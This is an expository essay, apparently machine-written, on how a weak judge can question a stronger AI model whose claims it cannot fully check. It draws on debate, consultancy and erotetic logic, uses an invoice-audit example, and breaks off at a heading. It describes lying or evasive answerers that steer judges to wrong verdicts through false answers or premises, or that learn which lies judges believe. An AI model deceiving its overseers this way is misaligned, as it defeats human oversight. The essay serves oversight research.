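# Formal theories of questioning and how a weak judge should question a stronger AI model

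## A weak judge questioning a stronger model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. One response is for a person or a smaller model to question the system that made a claim, or let a second system question it, and decide from the exchange whether the claim is true. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes its definition of the problem from Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 about using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. The paper reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

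The study of questions predates the problem of how a weak judge should question a stronger AI model. Erotetic logic examines what counts as an answer and how one question leads to another. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described inquiry as a game in which an inquirer draws conclusions and puts questions to a source. Game-theoretic semantics, also largely Hintikka's work, explains the truth of a sentence through a contest between a player who defends it and a player who attacks it. These theories all bear on which question to ask next, but their developers mostly had truthful or neutral sources in mind, and few people have applied the theories to AI. Computer scientists have studied untrusted answerers for decades, and since 2018 AI researchers have tested some of the resulting ideas on models and people.

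### Why the overseer has to ask

The judge is the less capable person or model that must decide whether a claim is true, and the answerer is the more capable model or expert that replies. Here, an answerer lies when it gives a false answer that favours its side, regardless of its internal state.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a model that drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the clients wanted, but a person shown a few suspect lines could quickly tell whether they contain a flaw. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe a similar case in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. An expert could read the same pages,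 but doing so to produce one training label would be impractical.

In both examples the judge is short of time. A judge may also lack access, because only the answerer has seen the document, or lack skill, as most people would when assessing a move by the Go program AlphaGo. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) builds its tests around this difference. In some tasks only the answerer reads the source article, and in others both sides see the same material but the judge is the weaker model. A question that brings out a missing passage is of little use to a judge who already has the passage but cannot follow the reasoning.

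The gap matters most when the judge's verdicts are used to train the model. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

### The invoice case

Suppose a company gives an AI model 1,024 invoices and a file of purchase orders, and the model reports that each invoice has a matching approved order. The judge can check whether one invoice matches one named order and whether someone approved that order. The judge doesn't have time to check the whole batch this way, or to search the file for the order that matches a given invoice. The documents are fixed, so the model can't change an order or add a new one.

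The obvious question is "Is the report right?" An honest answerer with a correct report says yes. A lying answerer with a false report also says yes. By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds that the report is right, after hearing an answer, are

odds after = odds before × P(answer | report right) / P(answer | report wrong).

If the answerer says yes in either case, the fraction equals 1 and the judge learns nothing. Asking a second model helps only as far as the judge already trusts it. Suppose the judge thinks that model has a chance *h* of being honest and competent, and expects it to say yes otherwise. The fraction is then 1/(1 − *h*), which rises with *h*.

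"Which order matches invoice 417?" is a better question. If no approved order matches the invoice, any order the answerer names will fail the judge's comparison with the invoice, and a refusal to name one is a warning sign. The judge never has to trust the answerer. The improvement comes more from asking for a specific order than from narrowing the subject to one invoice, since a liar can simply answer yes to "Does invoice 417 have a matching order?"

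The better question also has limits, because a pass on invoice 417 is evidence about that invoice only. If exactly one invoice is bad and the judge picks at random, the chance of picking the bad one is 1 in 1,024. Even checking a hundred different invoices at random would miss it about nine times in ten. A failure doesn't prove that the invoice is bad, since a careless model may name the wrong order for an invoice that has a correct one. Who picks the invoice also matters a great deal, because a pass may be worthless if the answerer can foresee or steer the choice.

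### Debate, consultancy and cross-examination

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a zero-sum game between two models that argue for opposed answers. Both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, and leaves out the beaches and the weather. The proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting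 as an empirical question.

The judge in this game asks no questions. Each debater chooses what its opponent must answer next by raising an objection. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) adds an interactive form in which the judge may ask for clarification or question either debater after each round. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judges only read the transcript. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also leaves out the judge's questions, and it departs further from the original game by having one model propose an answer and argue for it while a critic is free to agree or disagree.

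In any form of debate, the judge needs evidence they can check. Irving et al. remark that debating the outcome of a coin toss is useless if the coin is never shown. Michael et al. and Khan et al. use questions about stories the judge has not read. In these experiments the judge can check quotations, because the system confirms that the quoted words appear in the story. But the system cannot confirm that the words mean what the debater claims, or that the next paragraph does not contradict them.

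In the invoice example, the opponent would name one invoice that it claims has no matching order, the defender would have to produce an order for it, and the judge would compare the two documents. The judge would not have to check the other 1,023 invoices, but the method requires an opponent that tries to find the bad one. Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth. Guan and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

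In consultancy, one answerer, called the consultant, argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, with an even chance that the consultant is assigned the wrong answer. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a rater hears from a single persuasive source and cannot tell when it is misleading. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

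Here the judge chooses every question and the consultant answers. The judge can verify the same quotations as in a debate, but no one will point out a passage that the consultant left out. In the invoice example, the judge has to find number 417 without help.

In cross-examination, the judge or an opponent adversarially questions whoever made a claim, so it can take place inside a debate or a consultancy. The practice comes from the courts. In *Profiles of Dialogue for Repairing Faults in Arguments from Expert Opinion*, Koszowy and Walton (2017) study the cross-examination of a software engineer in an intellectual property lawsuit and address arguments from expertise that forestall questions.

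*Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to debate after watching human debaters evade questions. In a dispute about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and then asked a question in return. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later exchange, and show the judge the reply. The debater chooses the question, and the judge, who may know no physics, can at least see whether two statements from the same source agree.

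### Four jobs a question can do

These protocols use questions for different purposes, and advice that suits one purpose can be poor for another.

People usually ask questions to obtain information. A judge who asks "How many orders are in the file?" learns something only if the answerer replies truthfully. Otherwise the judge has a number and no reason to believe it. Elasky and colleagues draw a related distinction, in which a judge can treat what a critic says as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise.

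A question can also commit the answerer to a position that it cannot later change. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), partly on the ground that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". Asked what "between" means, the debater settles on numbers above 5 and up to 10. Only 7 qualifies, so two is wrong. A looser reading that included 5 would have made two correct, but the smaller counts would then no longer have supported the total. The question removes the ambiguity that the false claim depended on, without giving the judge any new fact about primes.

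In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) consider how to choose such questions for oral examinations and political interviews. They want a question that the interviewee cannot evade and cannot answer without revealing a principle. In their formal example, one argument holds up however a person ranks the values at stake, but the reasons it holds up depend on the ranking. Asking whether the person accepts the argument is therefore pointless, so the interviewer has to ask how they defend it, which reveals the ranking. The two invoice questions differ in a similar way, although Bench-Capon and colleagues do not draw the parallel with AI oversight.

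Testing consistency takes at least two answers. If the answerer matches invoice 417 to order 88, the judge can later ask which invoices order 88 covers. If the list omits 417, the judge knows, without opening the file, that at least one answer is false. Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon model this kind of questioning in *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues*. They distinguish it from seeking information because the questioner may already hold a view on the matter and wants to expose the respondent's. In their game, the respondent can accept a proposition, deny it or decline to comment. The questioner wins by showing that the replies cannot all be right, or by working out a view that the respondent withheld. Consistency tests cannot catch a liar whose answers all agree, and the paper gives a small case in which the questioner has no way to detect that the respondent is misreporting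 its views.

The remaining job is to direct a check, which means getting the answerer to point to something the judge can inspect alone. In the published example closest to the invoice case, Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether a speaker called Lee can attend two of the sessions, and the model must point to their entries in the schedule. One runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, so the claim is false, whatever explanation the model adds.

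Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. A request for clarification may help the organiser decide where to look next, but it doesn't count as evidence for the claim. Although this strict rule excludes much of what people do when they question an expert, it explains why "Which order matches invoice 417?" is useful even if the model lies. The question also obtains information and commits the model to an answer, but its value against deception comes from the comparison that follows.

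### Who should ask, and what survives a lie

The evidence bears on whether the judge should choose the questions. The judge knows best what it has failed to understand, which is a reason to let it ask. But a judge who cannot do the task may have no idea where a fault would be, and a clever answerer can lead it from one harmless question to the next. An opponent, a random draw or a fixed procedure could choose the questions instead. The evidence also bears on whether a good question is still good when the answer may be false. A question that halves the possibilities when the source is truthful may leave the judge confident in the wrong half when the source lies.

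Logical theory can show what a question presupposes, which answers would settle it, and which further question would bring the inquirer closer to a conclusion. Most of this work assumes that the answers are true. Results that depend on this assumption can help organise an inquiry, but they don't protect the inquirer against false answers.

Theorems from complexity theory can give that protection, because they can cover every strategy a dishonest answerer might use. They can also establish that a question chosen by an opponent or at random is enough for a judge with stated powers. But these theorems assume an idealised judge. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm to prove their theorem, and they describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only". Zhang and colleagues allow the human to make mistakes in carrying out a check, but anyone applying their theorem must supply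 a bound on how often that happens.

Only experiments can show what actual judges ask and whether their questions help them, but the design of the experiments limits what they can show. Debate and consultancy differ in the number of answerers as well as in the role of the judge's questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the questions. Comparing interactive with ordinary debate comes closer to isolating it. The models told to lie in these experiments may also be poor liars. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained the models in their study to be honest, among other things, which may make it harder for a model to argue for a falsehood. They also did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, and the theoretical guarantees for debate hold only for debaters that have finished such training. A question that exposes a model prompted to lie might not expose one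 that has learned, over many rounds of training, which lies the judge believes.

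## How erotetic logic derives one question from another

### What counts as an answer

Erotetic logic, named after the Greek word for a question, begins with what counts as an answer, which a judge has to know before asking whether an answer is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, many theories start from C. L. Hamblin's idea that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. In 1976, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel required that an answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question". Logicians call this a direct answer, and it may be false. The direct answers to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" are that there was a quorum and that there was none.

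A judge can catch some evasions by fixing the set of direct answers in advance. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be a yes-or-no question or a choice among three countries. "Does order 88 or order 91 match invoice 417?" is ambiguous in the same way, so an answerer can reply "yes" without naming an order for the judge to inspect. Theorists disagree about how much a reply must contain. If the question is who was US president in 1978, most want a reply that identifies Jimmy Carter, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Braun would also count "someone over three inches tall" as correct. The judge needs the stricter standard because an evasive answerer can nearly always find a vague reply that is true.

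In Belnap and Steel's definition, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Who approved order 88?" presupposes that someone approved it. A question is sound if at least one of its direct answers is true, so a false presupposition makes a question unsound. The helpful reply is then a corrective answer, such as "No one approved it", which rejects every direct answer.

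Some answerers do not offer the correction. Łupkowski's *Cooperative answering and Inferential Erotetic Logic* describes a student who is thinking of taking a course and asks how many people failed it last semester. The course did not run that semester. A secretary would say so, but most database systems would return "None", and the student might conclude that the course is easy.

A loaded question can mislead a judge in the same way. Suppose the judge asks, "How many of these approvals did the auditors reject?" If no auditor has opened the file, "none" is a true answer, but the judge concludes that the auditors passed everything. Checking the answer won't expose the mistake, because it comes from what the question presupposes. The judge can ask about the presupposition first ("Did the auditors review the approvals?"). A liar may still say yes, but it then has to state a falsehood that someone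 could check, rather than just leave the judge's mistake uncorrected.

Later theories changed the test for what counts as an answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984 that only exhaustive answers count, and that these exclude one another and together cover every possibility. This works poorly for "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", because it is unclear what the exhaustive answer would be. Inquisitive semantics, which several logicians developed from about 2009, counts a response as an answer if it resolves the issue the question raises. A response that adds information to an answer is therefore an answer too. On this view, "Order 88, which the finance director approved in May" answers "Which order matches invoice 417?", though it contains more than the judge asked for. The claim about approval may be false even if the order is correct, so the judge should check the two parts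 separately.

### When one question implies another

Knowing the possible answers to a question doesn't settle what to ask next. The Polish logician Andrzej Wiśniewski developed inferential erotetic logic, mostly in the 1990s, to explain when a person can validly infer a question, much as one infers a conclusion. (In Hintikka's inquiry game, questions bring in new information but never serve as premises.)

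*Questions and Inferences* (Wiśniewski, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of inference. In one, a person derives a question from statements alone, and those statements must guarantee that the question has a true answer without settling which answer is true. For example, someone who knows that Andrew is rich, and that if Andrew is rich he is happy, has no reason to ask whether Andrew is happy.

A person can also arrive at a new question while trying to answer an old one, and this kind of derivation matters most to a judge. Wiśniewski gives two examples in which the derivation fails. "Is Andrew a logician?" does not lead to "Is Andrew married?", and "Where did Andrew leave for: Chicago or New York?" does not lead to "Did Andrew leave for the US?" The new questions have true answers, but those answers do not help answer the old ones. A judge who wants to know whether order 88 covers invoice 417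 would make the same mistake by asking whether both documents are in English.

The formal definition uses a relation between sets of statements. A set X multiple-conclusion entails a set Y, written X ⊫ Y, if at least one statement in Y is true whenever every statement in X is true. X need not settle which one. If there is a cat in the room and Andrew, Paul or Dorothy let it in, then one of the three statements that name a culprit must be true, but nobody can yet tell which. Let dQ stand for the set of direct answers to a question Q. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, defines erotetic implication in two clauses. A question Q implies a question Q₁ on the basis of a set of statements X if and only if

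(i) for each A ∈ dQ, X ∪ {A} ⊫ dQ₁; and

(ii) for each B ∈ dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that X ∪ {B} ⊫ Y.

The first clause requires the new question to be sound, meaning that it has a true answer, whenever the old question is sound and the premises are true. The second clause makes the new question useful by requiring that each of its answers, combined with the premises, confine the truth to some but not all of the old question's answers.

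Wiśniewski (2017), in *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, illustrates both clauses with the cat. The old question is whether Andrew, Dorothy or Paul let it in. The premises are that Andrew did so if and only if the cat is black, and that Dorothy or Paul did so if and only if it is grey. These imply the question "Is the cat black, or is it grey?" Each answer to the old question determines the cat's colour, which satisfies the first clause. The answer "black" leaves only Andrew and "grey" leaves Dorothy and Paul, which satisfies the second. "Grey" doesn't settle the old question, but the clause doesn't require it to. The new question is also what Wiśniewski calls risky, since it would have no true answer if the cat were white. In that case none of the three let the cat in, so the old question would be unsound too.

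### A search scenario for one invoice

An erotetic search scenario is a tree of questions that sets out what to ask after each possible answer. It starts from a main question and some initial premises, none of which may be a direct answer to that question. Every path ends in a direct answer to the main question. Each auxiliary question must be implied by an earlier question in the tree, alone or together with earlier statements. Wherever the plan calls for an answer, the tree has one branch for every direct answer.

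Wiśniewski's simplest example is a scenario for the question ?*p* ("Is it the case that *p*?") with the premise "*p* if and only if *q* and *r*". To apply it to the invoices, suppose the judge has asked which order matches invoice 417 and the answerer has named order 88. Let *p* be "invoice 417 has a matching, approved order", *q* "order 88 matches invoice 417" and *r* "someone approved order 88". In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if".

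| Step | Formula | In the invoice case | What licenses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?p | Does invoice 417 have a matching, approved order? | Main question |
| 2 | p ↔ (q ∧ r) | It does if and only if order 88 matches it and someone approved order 88. | Initial premise |
| 3 | ?(q ∧ r) | Do both conditions hold? | Steps 1 and 2 imply it |
| 4 | ?{q∧r, q∧¬r, ¬q∧r, ¬q∧¬r} | Which of the four combinations holds? | Step 3 implies it |
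| 5 | ?q | Does order 88 match invoice 417? | Step 4 implies it |
| 6, if no | ¬q, so ¬p | The invoice has no matching, approved order. | The answer and step 2 entail it |
| 6, if yes | q, then ?r | Did someone approve order 88? | Step 4 implies it |
| 7, if no | ¬r, so ¬p | The invoice has no matching, approved order. | The answer and step 2 entail it |
| 7, if yes | r, so p | The invoice has a matching, approved order. | The answers and step 2 entail it |

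The plan requires answers to only two auxiliary questions, ?q and ?r, which Wiśniewski calls queries. Steps 3 and 4 are intermediate questions that nobody has to answer. The definition requires step 4 because ?q would fail the second clause if it were derived directly from step 3. Learning that order 88 matches the invoice rules out neither "yes" nor "no" as the answer to step 3, but it does rule out two of the four combinations in step 4. A question can therefore be two valid steps away from another without following from it directly, so erotetic implication is not transitive.

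The premise in step 2 makes two claims. The first, that the invoice has a matching, approved order if order 88 matches and someone approved it, is true by the meaning of the words. For the second, that no order except 88 would do, the judge has only the answerer's claim as evidence. A judge who personally confirms the match and the approval can therefore conclude that invoice 417 is in order without trusting the answerer. After a mismatch, the judge could conclude that the invoice has no matching, approved order only by trusting the answerer that has just been wrong.

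### The Golden Path Theorem and its limits

The main guarantee for these plans is Wiśniewski's Golden Path Theorem. If the main question is sound and all the initial premises are true, every scenario for them contains at least one path that ends in a true direct answer to the main question. Every statement on that path is true, and every question on it is sound.

The main question is sound, meaning that it has a true direct answer, and the first clause of erotetic implication ensures that every question below it in the tree is sound too. The tree has a branch for every direct answer to a query, so it always has a branch for a true one. Statements deduced from true statements are also true. Since the tree is finite, anyone who takes the true branch at every query must reach a true answer to the main question.

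An answerer that lies can send the judge down another branch. Suppose someone approved order 88, but the order doesn't match invoice 417. The golden path runs from step 5 straight to "no matching, approved order". If the answerer falsely says that the order matches and the judge believes it, the judge next asks whether the order was approved, gets a truthful yes, and concludes that the invoice is in order. Every inference is valid, and nothing in the scenario shows that the judge has left the golden path, because both replies are consistent with the premise.

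Wiśniewski's framework distinguishes hypothetical moves from information-gaining ones, and a suspicious judge could use this distinction, though the 2004 paper doesn't discuss liars. A hypothetical move introduces an answer only because it is one of the possible answers, while an information-gaining move introduces an answer that the inquirer has reason to regard as reliable, such as one from a trusted source. A judge can treat every reply from an untrusted model as hypothetical until an independent check confirms it. The theorem then applies to the checked answers, and the model suggests which branch to check.

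A judge can establish some conclusions without relying on any answers. For example, to decide whether "if p, then p or q" is true, Wiśniewski's scenario first asks whether *p* is true. If it isn't, the conditional holds. If it is, the scenario turns to "p or q" by asking about *p* again and, if the reply is now no, about *q*. The only path to the verdict "false" therefore contains both *p* and not-*p*. Wiśniewski proves that a claim is a logical truth if its scenario has paths to both verdicts and every path to the negative one contains such a contradiction. The converse also holds for propositional logic, so every logical truth has a scenario with this property. The judge can establish that such a claim is true by inspecting the tree, however much the answerer lies, and the answerer could lead the judge to the wrong verdict only by openly contradicting itself. But this method covers only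 logical truths, so it can't settle factual questions such as whether a company approved an order.

For ordinary questions, a judge can use embedding to break a query into easier ones. Suppose the judge can't tell at a glance whether order 88 matches invoice 417 (?q), but knows that an order matches an invoice if and only if the supplier and the amount are the same. The judge can then build a second scenario, with ?q as its main question and queries about the supplier and the amount, and insert it where ?q stood in the first scenario. The steps that followed "yes" or "no" still follow the same answer, and the result is a new scenario for the original question if it meets some technical conditions. The inserted scenario must have a path to every direct answer to ?q, since otherwise part of the original scenario would have no answer to follow.

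Repeated embedding suits a weak judge because it can continue until the judge can check every query. Wiśniewski recommends building scenarios whose queries are accessible in this sense. However, the new scenario depends on the premises of both old ones, and the Golden Path Theorem applies only if all those premises are true. If the company also requires the dates to agree, the judge's definition of a match is wrong, and the judge can reach a wrong verdict even after checking the supplier and the amount perfectly.

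### An interrogator facing an unknown machine

The closest published application of this logic to questioning an AI system concerns the Turing test. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, reconstructs the test's rules from several of Alan Turing's texts. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen party and must decide whether it is a machine. Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines. He let them ask about anything and compared their questions to those in a law court. The machine could use tricks, such as pausing before a reply or making spelling mistakes.

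The Turing test resembles the oversight problem in that a non-expert judge questions an answerer that tries to mislead. But the interrogator wants to know what the answerer is, while an overseer wants to know whether something the answerer said is true. Łupkowski (2011), in *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test*, makes the two more alike by treating the test as a dispute over a claim. The player opens with "I am a human", the interrogator asks questions for a finite number of rounds, and the game ends with a verdict on that claim.

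Łupkowski describes two strategies that start from different premises. The first uses sufficient conditions for being human. If *A* stands for "the player is a human", the premises are B₁ → A to Bₙ → A, plus a premise that a player who meets none of the conditions is not a human. The interrogator tests the conditions in turn, and the game ends with the verdict "human" as soon as the player meets one, or "not human" if the player fails all *n*. The second strategy uses necessary conditions, A → C₁ to A → Cₙ, plus a premise that a player who meets all of them is a human. Here the game ends with "not human" as soon as the player fails one condition, and the verdict is "human" only if the player meets them all.

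The choice of strategy matters a great deal when the player is trying to deceive. Suppose a machine has an even chance of faking each of ten conditions, independently. Under the sufficient-condition strategy, it needs only one success, so it passes with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. Under the necessary-condition strategy, it must fake all ten, and its chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But this stricter strategy would also reject about four in ten humans if each had a 95 per cent chance of passing each test. Łupkowski suggests combining the strategies in real tests and adding statistical rules, such as a required proportion of satisfactory answers.

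Both patterns appear in the invoice case. The report is correct only if all 1,024 invoices are in order, so each invoice being in order is a necessary condition, and one bad invoice refutes the report. For a single invoice, one matching, approved order is enough, so each order in the file offers a sufficient condition. If the judge asks which order matches the invoice, it has only one of those conditions to test.

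The conditions in these scenarios are not things to ask the player outright. Łupkowski takes an example from Turing. An interrogator who believes that a human could play chess might ask, "Can you play chess?" The answer would only be a declaration. Setting the player a specific chess problem is far more informative. So Łupkowski separates the questions that interrogators put to themselves from the questions they put to the player. A typical premise has the form

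F(w, a, Q) ∧ U(a, o, Q) → C(a),

which means: if I set the condition *w* for a task and ask player *a* the question *Q*, and *a* gives back the answer *o*, then *a* is a human. The player hears only *Q*. The interrogator privately asks whether the player gave back *o*.

This separation does more to protect a judge from deception than anything else in the framework, although Łupkowski doesn't present it in those terms. The Golden Path Theorem leads a judge to the truth only if the answers to the queries are true. The judge has to rely on the player's honesty for a true answer to "Does the player play chess?", but can find the true answer to "Did the player give back this solution?" in the transcript, even if the player is dishonest. The premise that connects the solution to the conclusion remains uncertain. The judge must also be able to recognise the right solution, which is possible for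 a short chess problem and for a pair of documents, but not for every task on which a stronger model needs oversight.

In *Erotetic Search Scenarios*, Urbański and Łupkowski (2010) call an interrogator's private plan a hidden agenda and illustrate it with a detective story. On an island where vampires always tell the truth and zombies always lie, an inspector has to find out whether a suspect called Eugene is a vampire or a zombie. "Are you a vampire?" is useless, since every native would say yes. The inspector instead asks whether Eugene either is a vampire or is not one, and privately asks whether Eugene's answer is true. The true answer is yes for everybody, so a native who says no must be a zombie.

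One question is enough here because natives follow a fixed rule that the inspector knows. The inspector then learns that Eugene is not a native. He comes from an island of humans, who lie or tell the truth unpredictably, so the earlier conclusion no longer stands. The inspector makes a new plan, whose premises imply that Eugene is innocent if nobody saw him in the local mall. A lieutenant questions Eugene's friend Elyssa, who says he was not there. The plan returns "innocent", but Elyssa is also human and has lied.

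The inspector catches her by other means, reading her facial expressions and confronting her with a fake witness until she admits that Eugene was in the mall. The model represents the facial expressions as a further scenario, with premises such as "anyone who shows this behaviour while making a statement is lying". A judge who reads typed replies from an AI model has no comparable list of premises. Urbański and Łupkowski call the adequacy of their models "far from satisfactory" and attribute this to the simple semantics and modest inference rules of the underlying logic.

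Łupkowski and Wiśniewski's *Turing Interrogative Games* (2011) combines the logic of questions with recursion theory, the study of what a program can compute. The paper shows that, if certain conditions hold, every machine, even a thinking one, loses some interrogative game and so fails an instance of the Turing test. If the conditions do not hold, a machine's success need not be a convincing argument that it thinks. In either case, the interrogator's verdict is a poor guide to whether the machine thinks. The result is of limited use to an overseer, because a weak judge may be unable to find the game that a given machine loses, and a machine that loses one may still have given a correct report on the invoices.

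### Where relevance is not enough

A question can be relevant by the standard of erotetic implication and still produce no useful evidence. If a judge wants to answer "Is the report right?", the paraphrase "Is the report wrong?" meets that standard about as well as any question could, because either answer would settle the matter. Yet both questions are useless against a liar. The second clause measures how far an answer would narrow the possibilities if it were true. It doesn't measure how likely the answerer is to give that answer when it is false. A judge can use the clause to discard irrelevant questions, including those an opponent raises in a debate. Choosing among the relevant ones requires some idea of how the answerer behaves or what the judge can check.

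False premises can do as much harm as false answers. In another example, Wiśniewski asks whether Andrew left for Paris, London or Rome. The premises include that if Andrew flew by Air France he left for Paris, that if he did not fly by Air France he did not leave for Rome, and that he left for London if and only if he flew by BA or Ryanair. Suppose the second of these is false, and Andrew flew to Rome with some other airline. If a witness truthfully answers no to Air France, BA and Ryanair, the scenario returns "Paris". It has no path to Rome, so no set of answers could have led the judge to the truth.

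A weak judge would struggle to notice such a mistake. Wiśniewski remarks that designing a scenario for a particular domain seems to require a logician and an expert to work together. In AI oversight, the available expert may be the model under examination, and if the judge accepts its premises, the model can determine the verdict before the questioning starts. Łupkowski acknowledges that in the Turing test, the scenario guarantees that the interrogator will reach an answer, but not a true one. He calls the requirement that all the premises be true "a very strong assumption". The judge is safest with premises that hold by definition, like the first half of the invoice premise, or that an independent source can confirm.

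Even with true premises and honest answers, the logic doesn't determine which of two relevant questions to ask first, because the definition of a scenario includes neither how long a check takes nor how likely it is to fail. In the invoice scenario, a judge who confirms that order 88 matches and then finds no approval has wasted the first check, since the missing approval alone settles the matter. Asking about approval first would have given an equally valid scenario. Suppose comparing the documents takes ten minutes and reveals a mismatch 5 per cent of the time, while looking for the approval takes one minute and finds it missing 20 per cent of the time, independently of the match. Starting with the match takes 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 10.95 minutes on average, and starting with the approval takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 minutes. In general, the judge should start with the check that has the lower ratio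 of time to chance of failure.

The basic theory also doesn't measure how useful an answer would be. If the judge knows that exactly one of the 1,024 invoices is bad, "Is it among the first 512?" and "Is it invoice 1?" both satisfy the two clauses. With truthful answers, repeated halving finds the bad invoice in ten questions, while checking the invoices one at a time may take 1,023. Chlebowski, Kups and Komosinski studied how to generate and optimise scenarios automatically in 2017, but the basic theory only separates questions that narrow the possibilities from those that don't. Measures such as expected information gain can rank the questions that narrow the possibilities, provided the judge can put a probability on each answer, including the probability that it is a lie.

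## Hintikka's model of inquiry as a game of questions

### The moves of the game

Jaakko Hintikka's interrogative model of inquiry follows an inquirer who decides at each step whether to ask a question or to reason from what is already known. An erotetic search scenario, by contrast, sets out every branch of an inquiry in advance. Hintikka's *On the logic of an interrogative model of scientific inquiry* (1981) is an early paper on the model, and he was still working on it 25 years later. Hamami (2010) notes in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics* that the model has no uniform presentation, so the details vary from paper to paper.

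The inquirer starts with some premises T and tries to derive a conclusion C. In a deductive move, the inquirer draws a logical consequence from what they have so far. In an interrogative move, they put a question to a source of information and add the answer, if one comes, to the premises. Hintikka usually calls the source Nature, because he was thinking of observations and experiments, but *The Fallacy of Fallacies* (Hintikka, 1987) also allows the source to be a database, the inquirer's own memory or a witness in court. Nature is an unusual opponent because it has no goal and doesn't try to win.

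The inquirer may ask a question only after establishing its presupposition. Yes-no questions are always allowed, because they presuppose only that something is so or is not so. The game also needs a rule against asking the main question outright, since an answer would end the game in one move. Hintikka argues that "begging the question" originally meant breaking this rule. In the questioning contests of Plato's Academy, a player had to reach the answer to the main question through smaller questions and could not ask for it directly. A judge who asks "Is the report right?" makes the same mistake of asking the main question outright.

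One way to enforce the bar is to limit how complex an answer can be. Under Hintikka's Atomistic Postulate, the source reports only particular facts, such as whether order 88 matches invoice 417. The judge in the invoice case has a good reason to adopt this limit, because it can check a particular fact about two documents. But the judge would then need at least 1,024 such answers to establish the whole report. To show that even one invoice is bad, it would have to go through the file, because "no order matches" is a general claim.

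Mutanen, in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry as a Logic of Scientific Reasoning*, gives the model a compact notation. With M for the part of the world that the questions concern,

M : T ⊢ C

means that the inquirer can derive C from T with the help of answers about M. If the inquirer asks nothing, this reduces to ordinary deduction, T ⊢ C. If the source will answer anything, T no longer matters and the inquirer can establish whatever is true in M. A result called the Deduction Theorem, which Genot and Gulz (2016) explain in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning*, connects the two. Whatever an inquirer establishes by questioning follows by ordinary deduction from T and a finite number of answers. Answers are simply extra premises, so a false one does the same damage here as in a search scenario.

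### A game about one invoice

Suppose the judge wants to know whether invoice 417 is in order and has two premises from a trusted source:

- P1: An invoice is in order if some order matches it and the finance director signed that order.
- P2: Either the finance director or the purchasing clerk signed each order in the file.

The game could then run as follows.

| Move | Kind | Content | What permits it |
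|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Does any order match invoice 417? Answer: yes. | A yes-no question needs no earlier result |
| 2 | Question | Which order matches it? Answer: order 88. | Move 1 establishes that there is one |
| 3 | Deduction | The director or the clerk signed order 88. | P2 |
| 4 | Question | Which of them signed it? Answer: the director. | Move 3 establishes that one of them did |
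| 5 | Deduction | Invoice 417 is in order. | P1 and the answers to moves 2 and 4 |

If the answerer had not replied at move 4, the judge would have had to consider both cases and could not have reached a conclusion. The invoice is in order if the director signed, but the premises don't settle the matter if the clerk did. If the answerer had not replied at move 2, the judge could still have reasoned about "the matching order, whichever it is". Hintikka points out that a real name is more useful than a made-up one, because the inquirer can then ask about the thing it names. With the real name, the judge also knows which document to open.

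Move 1 only serves to make move 2 legal, and gives the judge no evidence against a liar. Hintikka also describes a version in which the inquirer may ask a question without first establishing its presupposition, as long as the answerer may deny the presupposition instead of answering. The judge could then open with "Which order, if any, matches invoice 417?" This version suits oversight better because it takes one fewer question and still lets an honest answerer report that there is no such order.

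### Legal moves and good moves

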